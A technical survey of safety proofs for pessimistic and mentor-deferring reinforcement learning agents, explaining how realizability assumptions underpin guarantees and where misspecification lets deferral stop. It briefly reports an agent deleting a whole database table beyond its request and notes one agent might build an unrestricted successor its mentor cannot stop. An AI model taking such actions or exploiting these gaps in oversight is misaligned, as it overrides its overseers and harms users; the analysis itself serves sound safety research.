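# Realizability assumptions in safety guarantees for pessimistic and mentor-deferring agents

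## Hypothesis classes, posteriors, mentors and pessimism

In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the process generating an agent's data is one of the hypotheses the agent already considers. It matters to AI safety because researchers have proved that some theoretical agents probably will not cause certain kinds of harm. These agents plan for the worst case they find plausible, hand control to a trusted human or program when they are unsure, or do both. Nearly all of the proofs assume realizability, which may well fail for a real agent. Judging how much that matters requires a few concepts, most of them from Bayesian statistics.

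### Environments and policies

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward. At each timestep, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that turns a history into a probability for each possible next action. An environment is a rule that turns a history and the latest action into probabilities for the next observation and reward.

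That definition is broad. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of an environment that sends no observations and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's last action was the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current timestep. Much of reinforcement learning theory uses a narrower class of environments, Markov decision processes, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. If there are finitely many states, the agent keeps returning to ones it knows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the broader definition, on the grounds that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. The value of a policy in an environment is the reward the agent can expect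 from the present on, usually with later rewards discounted.

### Bayes' rule and KL divergence on two coins

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of candidate environments. It gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights sum to 1. The true environment is μ, so w(μ) is its prior weight. After each timestep, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the actual observation and reward, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. The updated weights are the posterior.

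For example, suppose the class holds two models, a fair coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 and a loaded coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, each with prior weight 1/2. Four tosses give heads, heads, tails, heads. The fair model assigns this sequence probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and the loaded model assigns it 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024. The posterior weight of the loaded coin is therefore 0.1024 / (0.0625 + 0.1024), or about 0.62. For the next toss, the agent averages the two models by weight and predicts heads with probability 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8, or about 0.69.

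How quickly the evidence separates the models depends on their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Say the coin is in fact fair. Each head moves the logarithm of the odds by ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 toward the loaded model, and each tail moves it by ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92 toward the fair one. Heads and tails are equally common, so on average a toss moves the log-odds by about 0.22 toward the truth. That average is the KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

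D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

which here comes to 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223. It measures how badly the model predicts, and it is zero only when the model and the truth are the same distribution. After 100 tosses the expected log-odds are about 22, which corresponds to odds of several billion to one. The measure is not symmetric. If the loaded coin is the true one, the divergence of the fair model is 0.193.

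### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example in which an agent cannot safely learn about its environment by trial and error. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while taking action *b* once moves the agent to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. A second environment swaps *a* and *b*. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no basis for choosing its first action, and what it learns from a wrong choice cannot help it escape. Every algorithm therefore does badly in at least one of the two environments.

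Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find that nearly all of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes through some explicit or implicit assumption. Some results assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and some assume that the world resets after each attempt. Others, less obviously, score the agent only on how well it does from its current state, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as a success because no agent could do better from there. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate the difference between recoverable and irreversible mistakes with a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash and another that has only one car.

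Without these assumptions, thorough exploration looks harmful to the agent. In the *Curiosity* paper, Cohen and colleagues study agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any computable environment, which requires them to keep trying everything. They show that, unless the environment offers near-perfect reward forever, with probability 1 such an agent is either destroyed or becomes permanently unable to bring about its own destruction. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, this inability would amount to incapacitation.

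The difficulty now arises in practice too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that agents built on language models now take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting records and triggering payments. They cite a failure from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent deletes an entire database table when a user asks it to "get rid of" a single record.

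### Asking a mentor and planning for the worst

An agent that cannot safely get the knowledge it lacks by experiment has to get it from someone else. A mentor is a human or a trusted policy that can choose an action in the agent's place, and the agent defers when it hands over that choice. In Kosoy's pair of environments, one deferral is enough if the mentor always avoids traps and the agent knows this. If the mentor picks *a*, then *a* is safe, and the agent can carry on alone. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that a mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas an overseer who blocks dangerous actions must recognize every catastrophe in advance. The mentor also does not have to be especially good at the task, since the usual aim is an agent that does at least as well as its mentor while deferring less and less often.

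*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) stresses that the agent still needs a rule for when to ask, and the published rules differ considerably. Kosoy's agent defers unless every hypothesis it has not yet discarded allows that the mentor might take the action it intends. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when no situation it has experienced is close to the current one under a distance measure. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent defers when its own forecast of future reward drops below a fixed threshold, and also at random times that become rarer.

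Cohen and colleagues' imitator keeps a prior and posterior over models of the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between going left and going right, and the imitator finds two models plausible, one in which the mentor goes left with probability 0.5 and one in which the mentor goes left with probability 0.8. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, which is 0.5 for left and 0.2 for right. These add up to 0.7, so the imitator defers to the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the plausible models agree exactly, the lowest probabilities add up to 1 and the imitator always acts on its own.

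Pessimism governs how the agent chooses when it acts without the mentor. A pessimistic agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the hypotheses it still finds plausible. For example, a familiar action might be worth 0.6 under every hypothesis, while a new one is worth 1 under a hypothesis with posterior weight 0.9 and 0 under a hypothesis with weight 0.1. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its posterior values the new action at 0.9 and takes it. A pessimistic agent that counts both hypotheses as plausible values the new action at 0 and stays with the familiar one. Because such an agent explores very little, Cohen and Hutter leave exploration to a mentor.

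Ebtekar and Cohen make an agent similarly cautious without taking a minimum. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number −L, while the true rewards all lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose.

A capable mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. For such cases, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) lets the agent abstain from acting when its inputs look unfamiliar.

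### Three kinds of uncertainty

Deferral depends on the agent's uncertainty, which can be epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) or aleatoric (due to chance). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half, the same as for a coin toss. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but they could not find out the result of the toss in advance.

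A single prediction does not distinguish chance within a model from doubt between models. An agent that knows a coin is fair and an agent that spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias both predict heads with probability one half. Only the spread of predictions across the models differs, which is the reason for a deferral rule that responds to disagreement. Doubt between models is a good reason to ask for help, but chance within a model is a poor one, since the mentor cannot foresee the toss either.

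Hüllermeier and Waegeman also consider possibilities that no model contains, such as somebody swapping the coin halfway through or a new rule making "invalid" a possible outcome. A class of coins with fixed biases has no hypothesis for either event, so the spread of the agent's posterior does not reflect uncertainty about them. To express this uncertainty, the agent would have to weigh whole hypothesis classes against one another, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman do not think is feasible in practice. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes leaving it out as the most common perspective. The resulting figure for epistemic uncertainty then does not include the error of the class as a whole.

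This can permanently end deferral in the left-or-right imitator. Suppose the mentor goes left with probability 0.7, so that neither model is true. The KL divergence from the truth is about 0.082 for the 0.5 model and 0.028 for the 0.8 model, so each demonstration favors the 0.8 model by about 0.054 on average. If the imitator discards any model whose posterior weight drops below one in a million, it will usually have discarded the 0.5 model after about 250 demonstrations, though in an unlucky run it discards the better model instead. Either way, only one model remains, so no models can disagree and the probability of deferral is zero. The imitator learns about its mentor only when it defers, so it can never correct its error. If it kept the 0.8 model, it goes left 80% of the time from then on.

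Nobody would build a class of two models, and going left slightly too often is not a catastrophe. But the rule worked as intended. The agent asked the mentor while the models disagreed and stopped once the evidence had removed the disagreement, which can happen whether or not any of the models is true.

Something close to this happens with neural networks. A common way to estimate their uncertainty is to train several separately and measure how much they disagree. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, did this on an artificial curve that is hard to learn on its left side, where the data have almost no noise. The networks' average prediction there was systematically wrong, but the method attributed the error to noise in the data, and the measured disagreement stayed low. Networks of this kind can in principle represent such a curve, so the truth was not strictly outside the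 class. Regularization, the penalty on complicated solutions, kept the networks from fitting it. The consequence for a deferral rule would still be the same, because an error that all the models share does not show up as disagreement.

### Realizability as a link between beliefs and the world

Realizability rules out the trouble with the 70% mentor by assuming that the true environment has, in the words of *Embedded Agency* (2019), "at least *some* probability in the prior". The agent need not know which hypothesis is true, and w(μ) may be tiny. For an agent that models its mentor, the matching assumption is that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor models. Some proofs require one of these assumptions and some require both, and the exact form varies. Misspecification means that the assumption fails. *DEUP* (2021) notes that Bayesian methods commonly assume correct specification without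 saying so.

A safety proof needs an assumption like this to connect the agent's posterior to the actual world. The posterior is a set of weights on the agent's own hypotheses, while a safety guarantee concerns what will actually happen, with probabilities that μ determines. Bayes' rule alone does not connect the two, since an agent can apply it correctly even if all its hypotheses are false. If μ is one of the hypotheses, the agent's overall prediction is a weighted average that includes μ with weight w(μ), so the probability it gives to any sequence of events is at least w(μ) times the true one. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of μ by at most ln(1/w(μ)), over any length of time. For the two coins, this bound is ln 2, about 0.69, whether there are ten tosses or ten million. Because the bound does not grow with time, the agent cannot keep making large errors forever about what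 it observes.

*Embedded Agency* explains that when the true environment is not in the agent's hypothesis class, the same calculation still holds for every hypothesis in the class. The agent will predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Those predictions may be quite good or useless, and either way we learn little about whether the agent's actions are safe.

Safety proofs can rest on assumptions other than realizability. Plaut and colleagues put no prior on environments and instead assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity decreases. But a proof needs some assumption about the world. In Kosoy's mirror-image environments, an agent with no information about which one it faces can be unlucky whatever it does, however carefully it is designed. Needing an assumption is therefore hardly an objection to a safety proof.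 Whether realizability holds for any agent that people might build is a separate question. Ebtekar and Cohen, whose agent is among the most recent, still assume that the true environment is in the agent's mixture. An analysis that rests on this assumption does not apply when the assumption is false, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes of Bayesian reinforcement learning generally.

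## How a pessimistic agent's safety proof uses the true environment

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an unprecedented event. The theorem covers catastrophes that nobody knows how to define. Its proof requires the true environment to be in the hypothesis class. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proved a similar theorem for a simpler agent. Their safety proof does not use the true environment, although their other results about the agent do.

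### How the agent chooses and when it defers

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a posterior over a countable class of environments. The designer sets a number β between 0 and 1. At each timestep, the agent ranks the environments by posterior weight and adds them to a plausible set, starting from the top, until their total weight exceeds β. If three environments have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then β = 0.8 gives a plausible set of the top two, and β = 0.95 gives a set of all three.

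A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected discounted reward across the plausible environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Rewards and values lie between 0 and 1. Raising β can only add environments to the plausible set, so it can lower pessimistic values but never raise them.

The agent then decides whether to follow that policy or defer to the mentor. It keeps a second posterior, over a countable class of mentor-models, which it updates only when the mentor acts. It draws one environment and one mentor-model at random according to their posterior weights, and calculates how much reward the drawn mentor would get in the drawn environment. If that figure exceeds the pessimistic value plus a positive random number, the agent defers. For example, suppose the drawn mentor would get 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.5, and the random number is uniform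 between 0 and 2. The agent defers if the random number is below 0.4, which has probability 0.2.

The agent also defers whenever the highest pessimistic value is exactly 0, and this trigger matters more for safety. When the value is 0, every policy has some plausible environment in which it earns no further reward.

### Matching the mentor

Two of the results concern the agent's usefulness. With probability 1, the agent's own policy has at least as high a value as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability that the agent defers tends to 0.

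The proof is by contradiction. If the mentor's policy kept having a substantially higher value than the agent's, the agent would keep drawing the true environment and the true mentor-model, because their posterior weights do not tend to 0. Each such draw would give the agent a real chance of deferring, so it would observe the mentor often enough that every environment in the plausible set would predict the mentor's results accurately. The mentor's policy would then have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

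This argument requires realizability for both the environment and the mentor. It also requires the true rewards to stay above some positive minimum, so that the pessimistic value is 0 only finitely often. Cohen points out in a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent that if the rewards did reach 0, only the performance results would fail.

Both results are asymptotic and do not establish how long the agent takes. Their standard also covers only the agent's performance from its current position. An agent already in a trap could meet that standard, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

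### A copy of the truth in which the event ends all reward

An event E is a set of histories that each end in an action, and E happens when the agent's history, including the latest action, is in that set. The safety theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that, throughout the agent's life, only the mentor ever makes E happen for the first time. The bound is

1 − (1−β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

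The proof begins with an imaginary environment, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. The class must contain μ_E with some prior weight w(μ_E), but nobody has to write μ_E down or tell the agent about E. The constant c_E is w(μ_E)/w(μ).

Until E happens, μ and μ_E assign the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same number at every step, so the posterior weight of μ_E stays c_E times that of μ. However long the agent goes without E, it gets no evidence against E being a disaster.

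The plausible set covers more than β of the posterior, so it must include any environment with posterior weight above 1−β. Suppose μ_E is in the set. Any policy whose next action would make E happen is worth 0 in μ_E, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent prefers a policy with a positive pessimistic value and defers if there is none, so it does not cause E.

The proof must still show that the posterior weight of μ stays high enough to keep μ_E in the set. The weight can fall because chance events sometimes favor a false hypothesis. To bound the fall, Cohen and Hutter consider the inverse of the weight, 1/w(μ|h), where h is the history so far. This inverse is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its current value.

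The two coins from the previous section show why. Say the coin is fair, and the fair and loaded models each have weight 1/2, so the inverse weight of the fair model is 2. Heads lowers the fair model's weight to 0.5/1.3, so its inverse rises to 2.6. Tails raises the weight to 0.5/0.7, so its inverse falls to 1.4. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected inverse weight after the flip is the average of 2.6 and 1.4, which is still 2.

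By Doob's martingale inequality, the probability that a nonnegative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. In the coin example, the chance that the inverse weight ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 100, however many tosses there are. More generally, the probability that the truth's posterior weight ever falls to w(μ)/c is at most 1/c. Choosing c = c_E w(μ)/(1−β) gives the theorem.

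The proof uses realizability twice. First, the weight of the environment μ_E is a fraction of w(μ), so w(μ) must be positive. Second, the inverse weight is a martingale only because the data are drawn from μ. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, the average inverse weight after one toss would be 2.24 instead of 2. The proof does not need the mentor's true policy to be in the agent's class of mentor-models, because the agent defers when its pessimistic value is 0, whatever it believes about the mentor.

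### Why the class must also contain the copy

The class must contain the true environment μ and also μ_E for every event E the proof covers. An agent whose class contains only μ has correct beliefs, but if E yields high reward in μ, the agent will cause E at the first opportunity, whatever β is.

Cohen and Hutter get this closure by defining the class with a limit on computation. For example, the class might contain every environment that a program can simulate in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of timesteps. A program for μ_E can simulate μ and check at each step whether E has happened. If each check also takes polynomial time, so does the whole program, and μ_E is in the class. Designers therefore need only an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognize the catastrophe, and do not have to define it.

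That limit matters for delayed harm. In the theorem, an event happens at the moment of an action. Cohen's post notes that "the agent takes an action that will probably cause E eventually" is also an event, and it happens immediately. But recognizing it may require forecasting a large part of the world, so it may fall outside the class of events the theorem covers.

The theorem also concerns only the action that completes the event, so the agent's earlier actions can still make the event much more likely than it would be under the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. The reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices are slightly biased toward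 heads. E would have a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen eventually when the agent makes most of them.

This does not contradict the safety theorem. For β close enough to 1, the two results together imply that the mentor will probably make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, after the agent has brought the observer close to that point. Anyone who trusts a mentor not to cause a catastrophe must therefore also trust it in situations that the agent's earlier actions created. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent, whose mentors inherit the results of other policies' actions.

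### What a small prior weight costs

The bound on the probability of failure is (1−β)/(c_E w(μ)), so a small w(μ) requires a β very close to 1. If w(μ) is 2^-20, c_E is 2^-10, and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, then 1−β can be at most 0.01 × 2^-30, or about 9×10^-12, and the agent can leave out no more than that fraction of its posterior.

These figures are optimistic. A common prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit in its shortest description. Under such a prior, c_E = 2^-10 means that the event takes about ten bits to describe, little more than one typed character. If the true environment took 1,000 bits to describe, 1−β would have to be about 10^-306.

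Cohen and Hutter think the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could act alone for a long initial period, and the posterior at the end of it would become the new prior. If this raised the weight of the truth to 1/2, then 1−β in the first example could be as large as 5×10^-6, a great improvement. But demonstrations in which E never happens would not change c_E, because the ratio between the weights of μ_E and μ cannot change until E happens.

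With β this close to 1, the agent may be willing to do very little. In the first example, any hypothesis with a posterior weight above nine trillionths is in the plausible set, and a single one can rule out an action. In his post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen admits that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe. It would need more observations before it started to act, and it might never become much better than its human mentor.

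A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, gives the example of a hypothesis in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would have to avoid ferries on Tuesdays. The post suggests being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, or finding ways to make the dangerous hypotheses more complex so that less pessimism is enough. It also argues that an agent too pessimistic to act would be a graceful failure. This is true of the agent itself, but a developer whose safe agent does nothing may well lower β to get it to act.

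### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, is cautious because its prior allows rewards as low as −L, far below the true range of 0 to 1. It does not use a plausible set.

The agent has one or more mentors. A mentor chooses the next action whenever the best expected value the agent can find is as low as −1, a threshold called the safety trigger. To explore, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3) at each step t when no mentor is already in charge. That mentor keeps control for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay.

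The prior covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes every environment that a program can simulate. An environment with a description length of n bits has weight 2^−n. Such a prior includes environments that behave normally until some condition holds and then give a reward of −L forever. These environments get more weight when the condition is simpler.

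Ebtekar and Cohen make this precise using stopping complexity, which goes back to *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016). Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain it in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with directions for a driver on a long road. "The Nth exit" takes more bits the larger N is, but "the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because a driver at that exit has not yet seen the bridge.

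The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment, without looking ahead. The first occurrence of a simple event E always has low stopping complexity, because "halt the first time E happens" is a short program. An ordinary moment in the middle of a routine has no such description, and the shortest program that halts there may have to count the steps.

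A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a randomly generated program halts at exactly that moment. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities along a single history add up to less than 1. At most 1,000 moments in the agent's life can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more, so only a limited number of moments can count as very novel.

### A safety proof that copies every environment at once

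The proof applies the idea behind μ_E to the whole prior, not just to the true environment. Some programs in the prior begin with a fixed instruction to run two other programs side by side, an ordinary environment and a stopping program that reads the history. When the stopping program halts, the reward becomes −L forever.

The ordinary environment inside such a program can be any environment in the prior, so as a group these programs fit the past as well as the entire prior does. After any history, the agent therefore assigns −L from now on a probability of at least a fixed constant times the stopping probability of the present moment.

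Suppose the constant is 1/8 and the stopping probability is 1/1,000. The agent then assigns a probability of at least 1/8,000 to receiving −L forever. If L is 20,000, the expected value is at most 1 − 20,001/8,000, or about −1.5. That is below −1, so a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to the history plus the action the agent is considering, which stops the agent from taking a novel action.

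The result is that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C),

the agent's own policy never makes E happen before a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is a constant that does not depend on E, L or the history. This holds for every history, with no probability of failure.

The protection can continue after a mentor has caused E. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence only if n log₂²(n+1) exceeds L / 2^(K(E)+C). For example, if L is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors must have caused E 36 times before the agent can. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the first occurrence of E followed by any positive reward refutes μ_E, although "E happens a second time" is then a new event with its own constant.

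The proof relies on the prior being rich enough to contain all the copies, and it never uses the true environment μ. The copies fit the past as well as the agent's beliefs do, whether those beliefs are right or wrong, so the agent does not have to keep μ plausible. The safety theorem would still hold if μ were outside the class.

### How often the agent defers

Realizability returns when Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent is useful. They assume that the true environment is in the prior and that its rewards are never negative. Under these assumptions, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger holds is at most

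(L/(1−γ)) ln(1/w(μ)).

The argument uses the log-loss bound from the previous section. Each time the agent gives some probability to a negative reward that does not arrive, it predicts slightly worse than μ would have. The bound limits the total excess loss, so the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward at the very next step sum to at most ln(1/w(μ)) in expectation. To bring the expected value down to −1, the agent must give negative rewards a discounted probability of at least 1/L, which the bound allows only a limited number of times. The factor 1/(1−γ) accounts for rewards further in the future.

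The logarithm greatly reduces the effect of a small prior weight on this bound. If w(μ) is 2^-1000, then ln(1/w(μ)) is only about 693. With γ = 0.99 and L = 2^20, the bound is still about 7×10^10 steps of deferring, or about 2,300 years at one action per second. The true number may be far lower.

But L = 2^20 protects only against events for which K(E) + C is at most 20, and any catastrophe of interest will surely take more than 20 bits to describe. If K(E) were 1,000, L would have to be at least 2^1000, and the bound on safety deferrals would exceed 10^305. The 2020 bound grows exponentially with the complexity of both the environment and the event. Ebtekar and Cohen remove the exponential dependence on the environment's complexity, but not on the event's.

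A tempting choice of E, "the agent takes an action that no mentor would ever take", has a similar difficulty. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent avoids this event if the mentors are short programs. A human mentor is presumably not a short program, so L would have to be enormous to cover a human.

The agent also defers to mentors to explore, in addition to deferring for safety. The frequency of these exploratory deferrals approaches zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, at step one million the agent starts a mentor's turn with probability 1%, and each turn lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control roughly 70% of the time. That share falls to about 25% at step one billion and 4% at step one trillion.

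For performance, Ebtekar and Cohen bound regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best mentor. At each step they compare the value of the agent's policy with that of the best mentor from the same position and square the shortfall. The expected sum of these squares over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average per step tends to 0. This improves on the 2020 result, which has no rate, but the constants are very large. For a single mentor, one term in the bound is 4(L+2)² T^(2/3) ln(1/w(μ)). With the values above, this term is larger than T until T reaches about 3×10^46. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until T reaches that size.

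### The two sets of assumptions

| | Cohen and Hutter | Ebtekar and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| True environment in the class, for safety | Required; the bound on failure grows as 1/w(μ) | Not required |
| Other hypotheses in the class, for safety | For each event E, a copy of μ that pays 0 after E | All environments that a program can approximate from below |
| Form of the safety result | High probability | Every history |
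| True environment in the class, for usefulness | Required | Required; the bounds grow as ln(1/w(μ)) |
| Mentor's true policy in a class, for usefulness | Required | Not required |
| True rewards, for usefulness | Above a positive minimum | Never negative |

The 2026 assumptions no longer include the mentor's policy because the agent does not model its mentors. It hands control to them on a fixed schedule and learns about the environment from what happens next.

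Ebtekar and Cohen's newer agent makes weaker assumptions than Cohen and Hutter's, but it uses a prior that no computer can evaluate. Cohen and Hutter's agent can use a class with limits on time and memory, and they give an impractically slow algorithm that approximates its policy. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that a similar limit would work for their agent, though the result would also be very slow. Neither agent distinguishes good novelty from bad, so both will also avoid harmless or useful things that their mentors have never done. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor without its restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

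A practical version would have to replace the ideal prior with a learned approximation, which can bring back the full penalty for a small w(μ). *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a predictor that does almost as well as the ideal one on average over its training environments. An environment μ counts for only a fraction w(μ) of that average, so when w(μ) is small, the predictor can be very wrong in μ with little effect on the average.

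As a result, a term proportional to 1/w(μ) joins the logarithm in the bound on prediction error. For example, if w(μ) = 2^-20, the predictor's log loss per training episode is 0.001 bits worse than the ideal, and the agent acts as it did in training, then the logarithmic term is 20 and the new term is about 1,050. The new term grows if the agent visits situations that were rare in training, which a planner tends to do when its model is too optimistic about them. Suwandi proves that the dependence on 1/w(μ) is unavoidable in general, because infinitely many computable environments attain it.

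Suwandi also derives a more cautious trigger that makes the approximate agent defer whenever the ideal agent would. But even deferring exactly when the ideal agent does is not enough for safety. In one of Suwandi's counterexamples, the approximate agent does this and still fails to avoid the event.

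## Guarantees for imitators, delegating learners and harm guardrails

An agent that only copies its mentor does not have to predict the effects of its actions, so its hypothesis class can leave out the true environment. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, needs a single hypothesis that is right about both the environment and the mentor. A guardrail, which blocks actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high, needs a theory that is right about all of its data.

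### An imitator that needs only the mentor's policy

Cohen and colleagues' imitator has a countable class of models of the mentor. The class could contain every policy that a program can compute in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. Realizability here means that the mentor's real policy is one of the models. The environment can be anything, because the imitator never predicts observations. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the imitator, adds that the imitator can be bigger than the mentor it models. It therefore doesn't have the problem of fitting a model of the whole world, including itself, into its own memory.

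To choose the plausible set, the imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If three models have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then α = 0.15 keeps the top two, because 0.2 is more than 0.15 × 0.9 but 0.1 is less than 0.15 × 1. Lowering α to 0.05 keeps all three. The set never contains more than 1/α models.

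As in the earlier left-or-right example, the imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and defers to the mentor with the remaining probability, θ. If the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is no higher than the mentor's. Deferring adds θ times the mentor's probability, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor were in charge. If the mentor would never take an action, neither will the imitator. The proofs about harmful events depend on this inequality, which can fail if the mentor's policy is not in the class.

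Cohen and colleagues use a version of the martingale argument from the previous section to prove that the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Designers should therefore set α a few orders of magnitude below w, which requires estimating w. Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on how to do that.

They also prove that the imitator defers less and less often. Over the imitator's whole life, the expected sum of θ³ is at most

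|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The cube arises because the proof starts from a bound on the squared disagreement between plausible models at the times when the mentor acts. The mentor acts with probability θ, which contributes the third factor. The imitator may still defer infinitely often, but the expected number of deferrals in the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

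While the true model stays plausible, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the mentor's. Two more theorems compare whole histories, assuming that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. One shows that the KL divergence of the imitator's histories from the mentor's grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps. The other shows that if an event is unlikely enough when the mentor always acts, it is also unlikely under the imitator. This holds however bad the event is, whereas earlier formal work on imitation assumed a limit on how bad events could be. Deferral is important because, as *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* shows, merely keeping an advanced agent's KL divergence from a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy small does not reliably control the agent.

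### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. At each step, one client asks for a recommendation with probability 1/4 and the other two with probability 1/16 each; otherwise nobody asks. A recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the travel agent chooses "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities, so the class contains 3¹² = 531,441 mentor-models. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own preferences do.

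With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator deferred 487 ± 53 times per run in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and no client quit. Clients asked for about 12,300 recommendations per run, so the mentor made about 4% of them.

The imitator stayed cautious long after the evidence strongly favored one model. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model assigned a recommendation a probability of 0.222. The imitator used 0.111 because a rival model, with a posterior weight below one in a million, assigned it that lower probability.

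By design, the true mentor was one of the 531,441 models. The test is good evidence that the rule works when realizability holds, but it doesn't show how the rule performs with a mentor outside the class. Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability is not feasible in many settings, since a computational model of a mentor will always differ somewhat from the real one. They suggest that the imitator might still be safe if the best model in the class rarely causes bad events, but they do not prove it.

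The imitator also did far better in the test than the theorems guarantee. There are 17 possible actions, including doing nothing, so the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2×10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed the number of steps, 32,768. Over a full run, the theorem about unlikely events applies only to events whose probability under the mentor is below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The only useful numerical bound here limits the probability of losing the true model to about five in a billion.

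The bound on deferrals is large partly because α must be smaller than w. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better rate is possible. Like Cohen and Hutter, they suggest starting with a long run of demonstrations to raise w.

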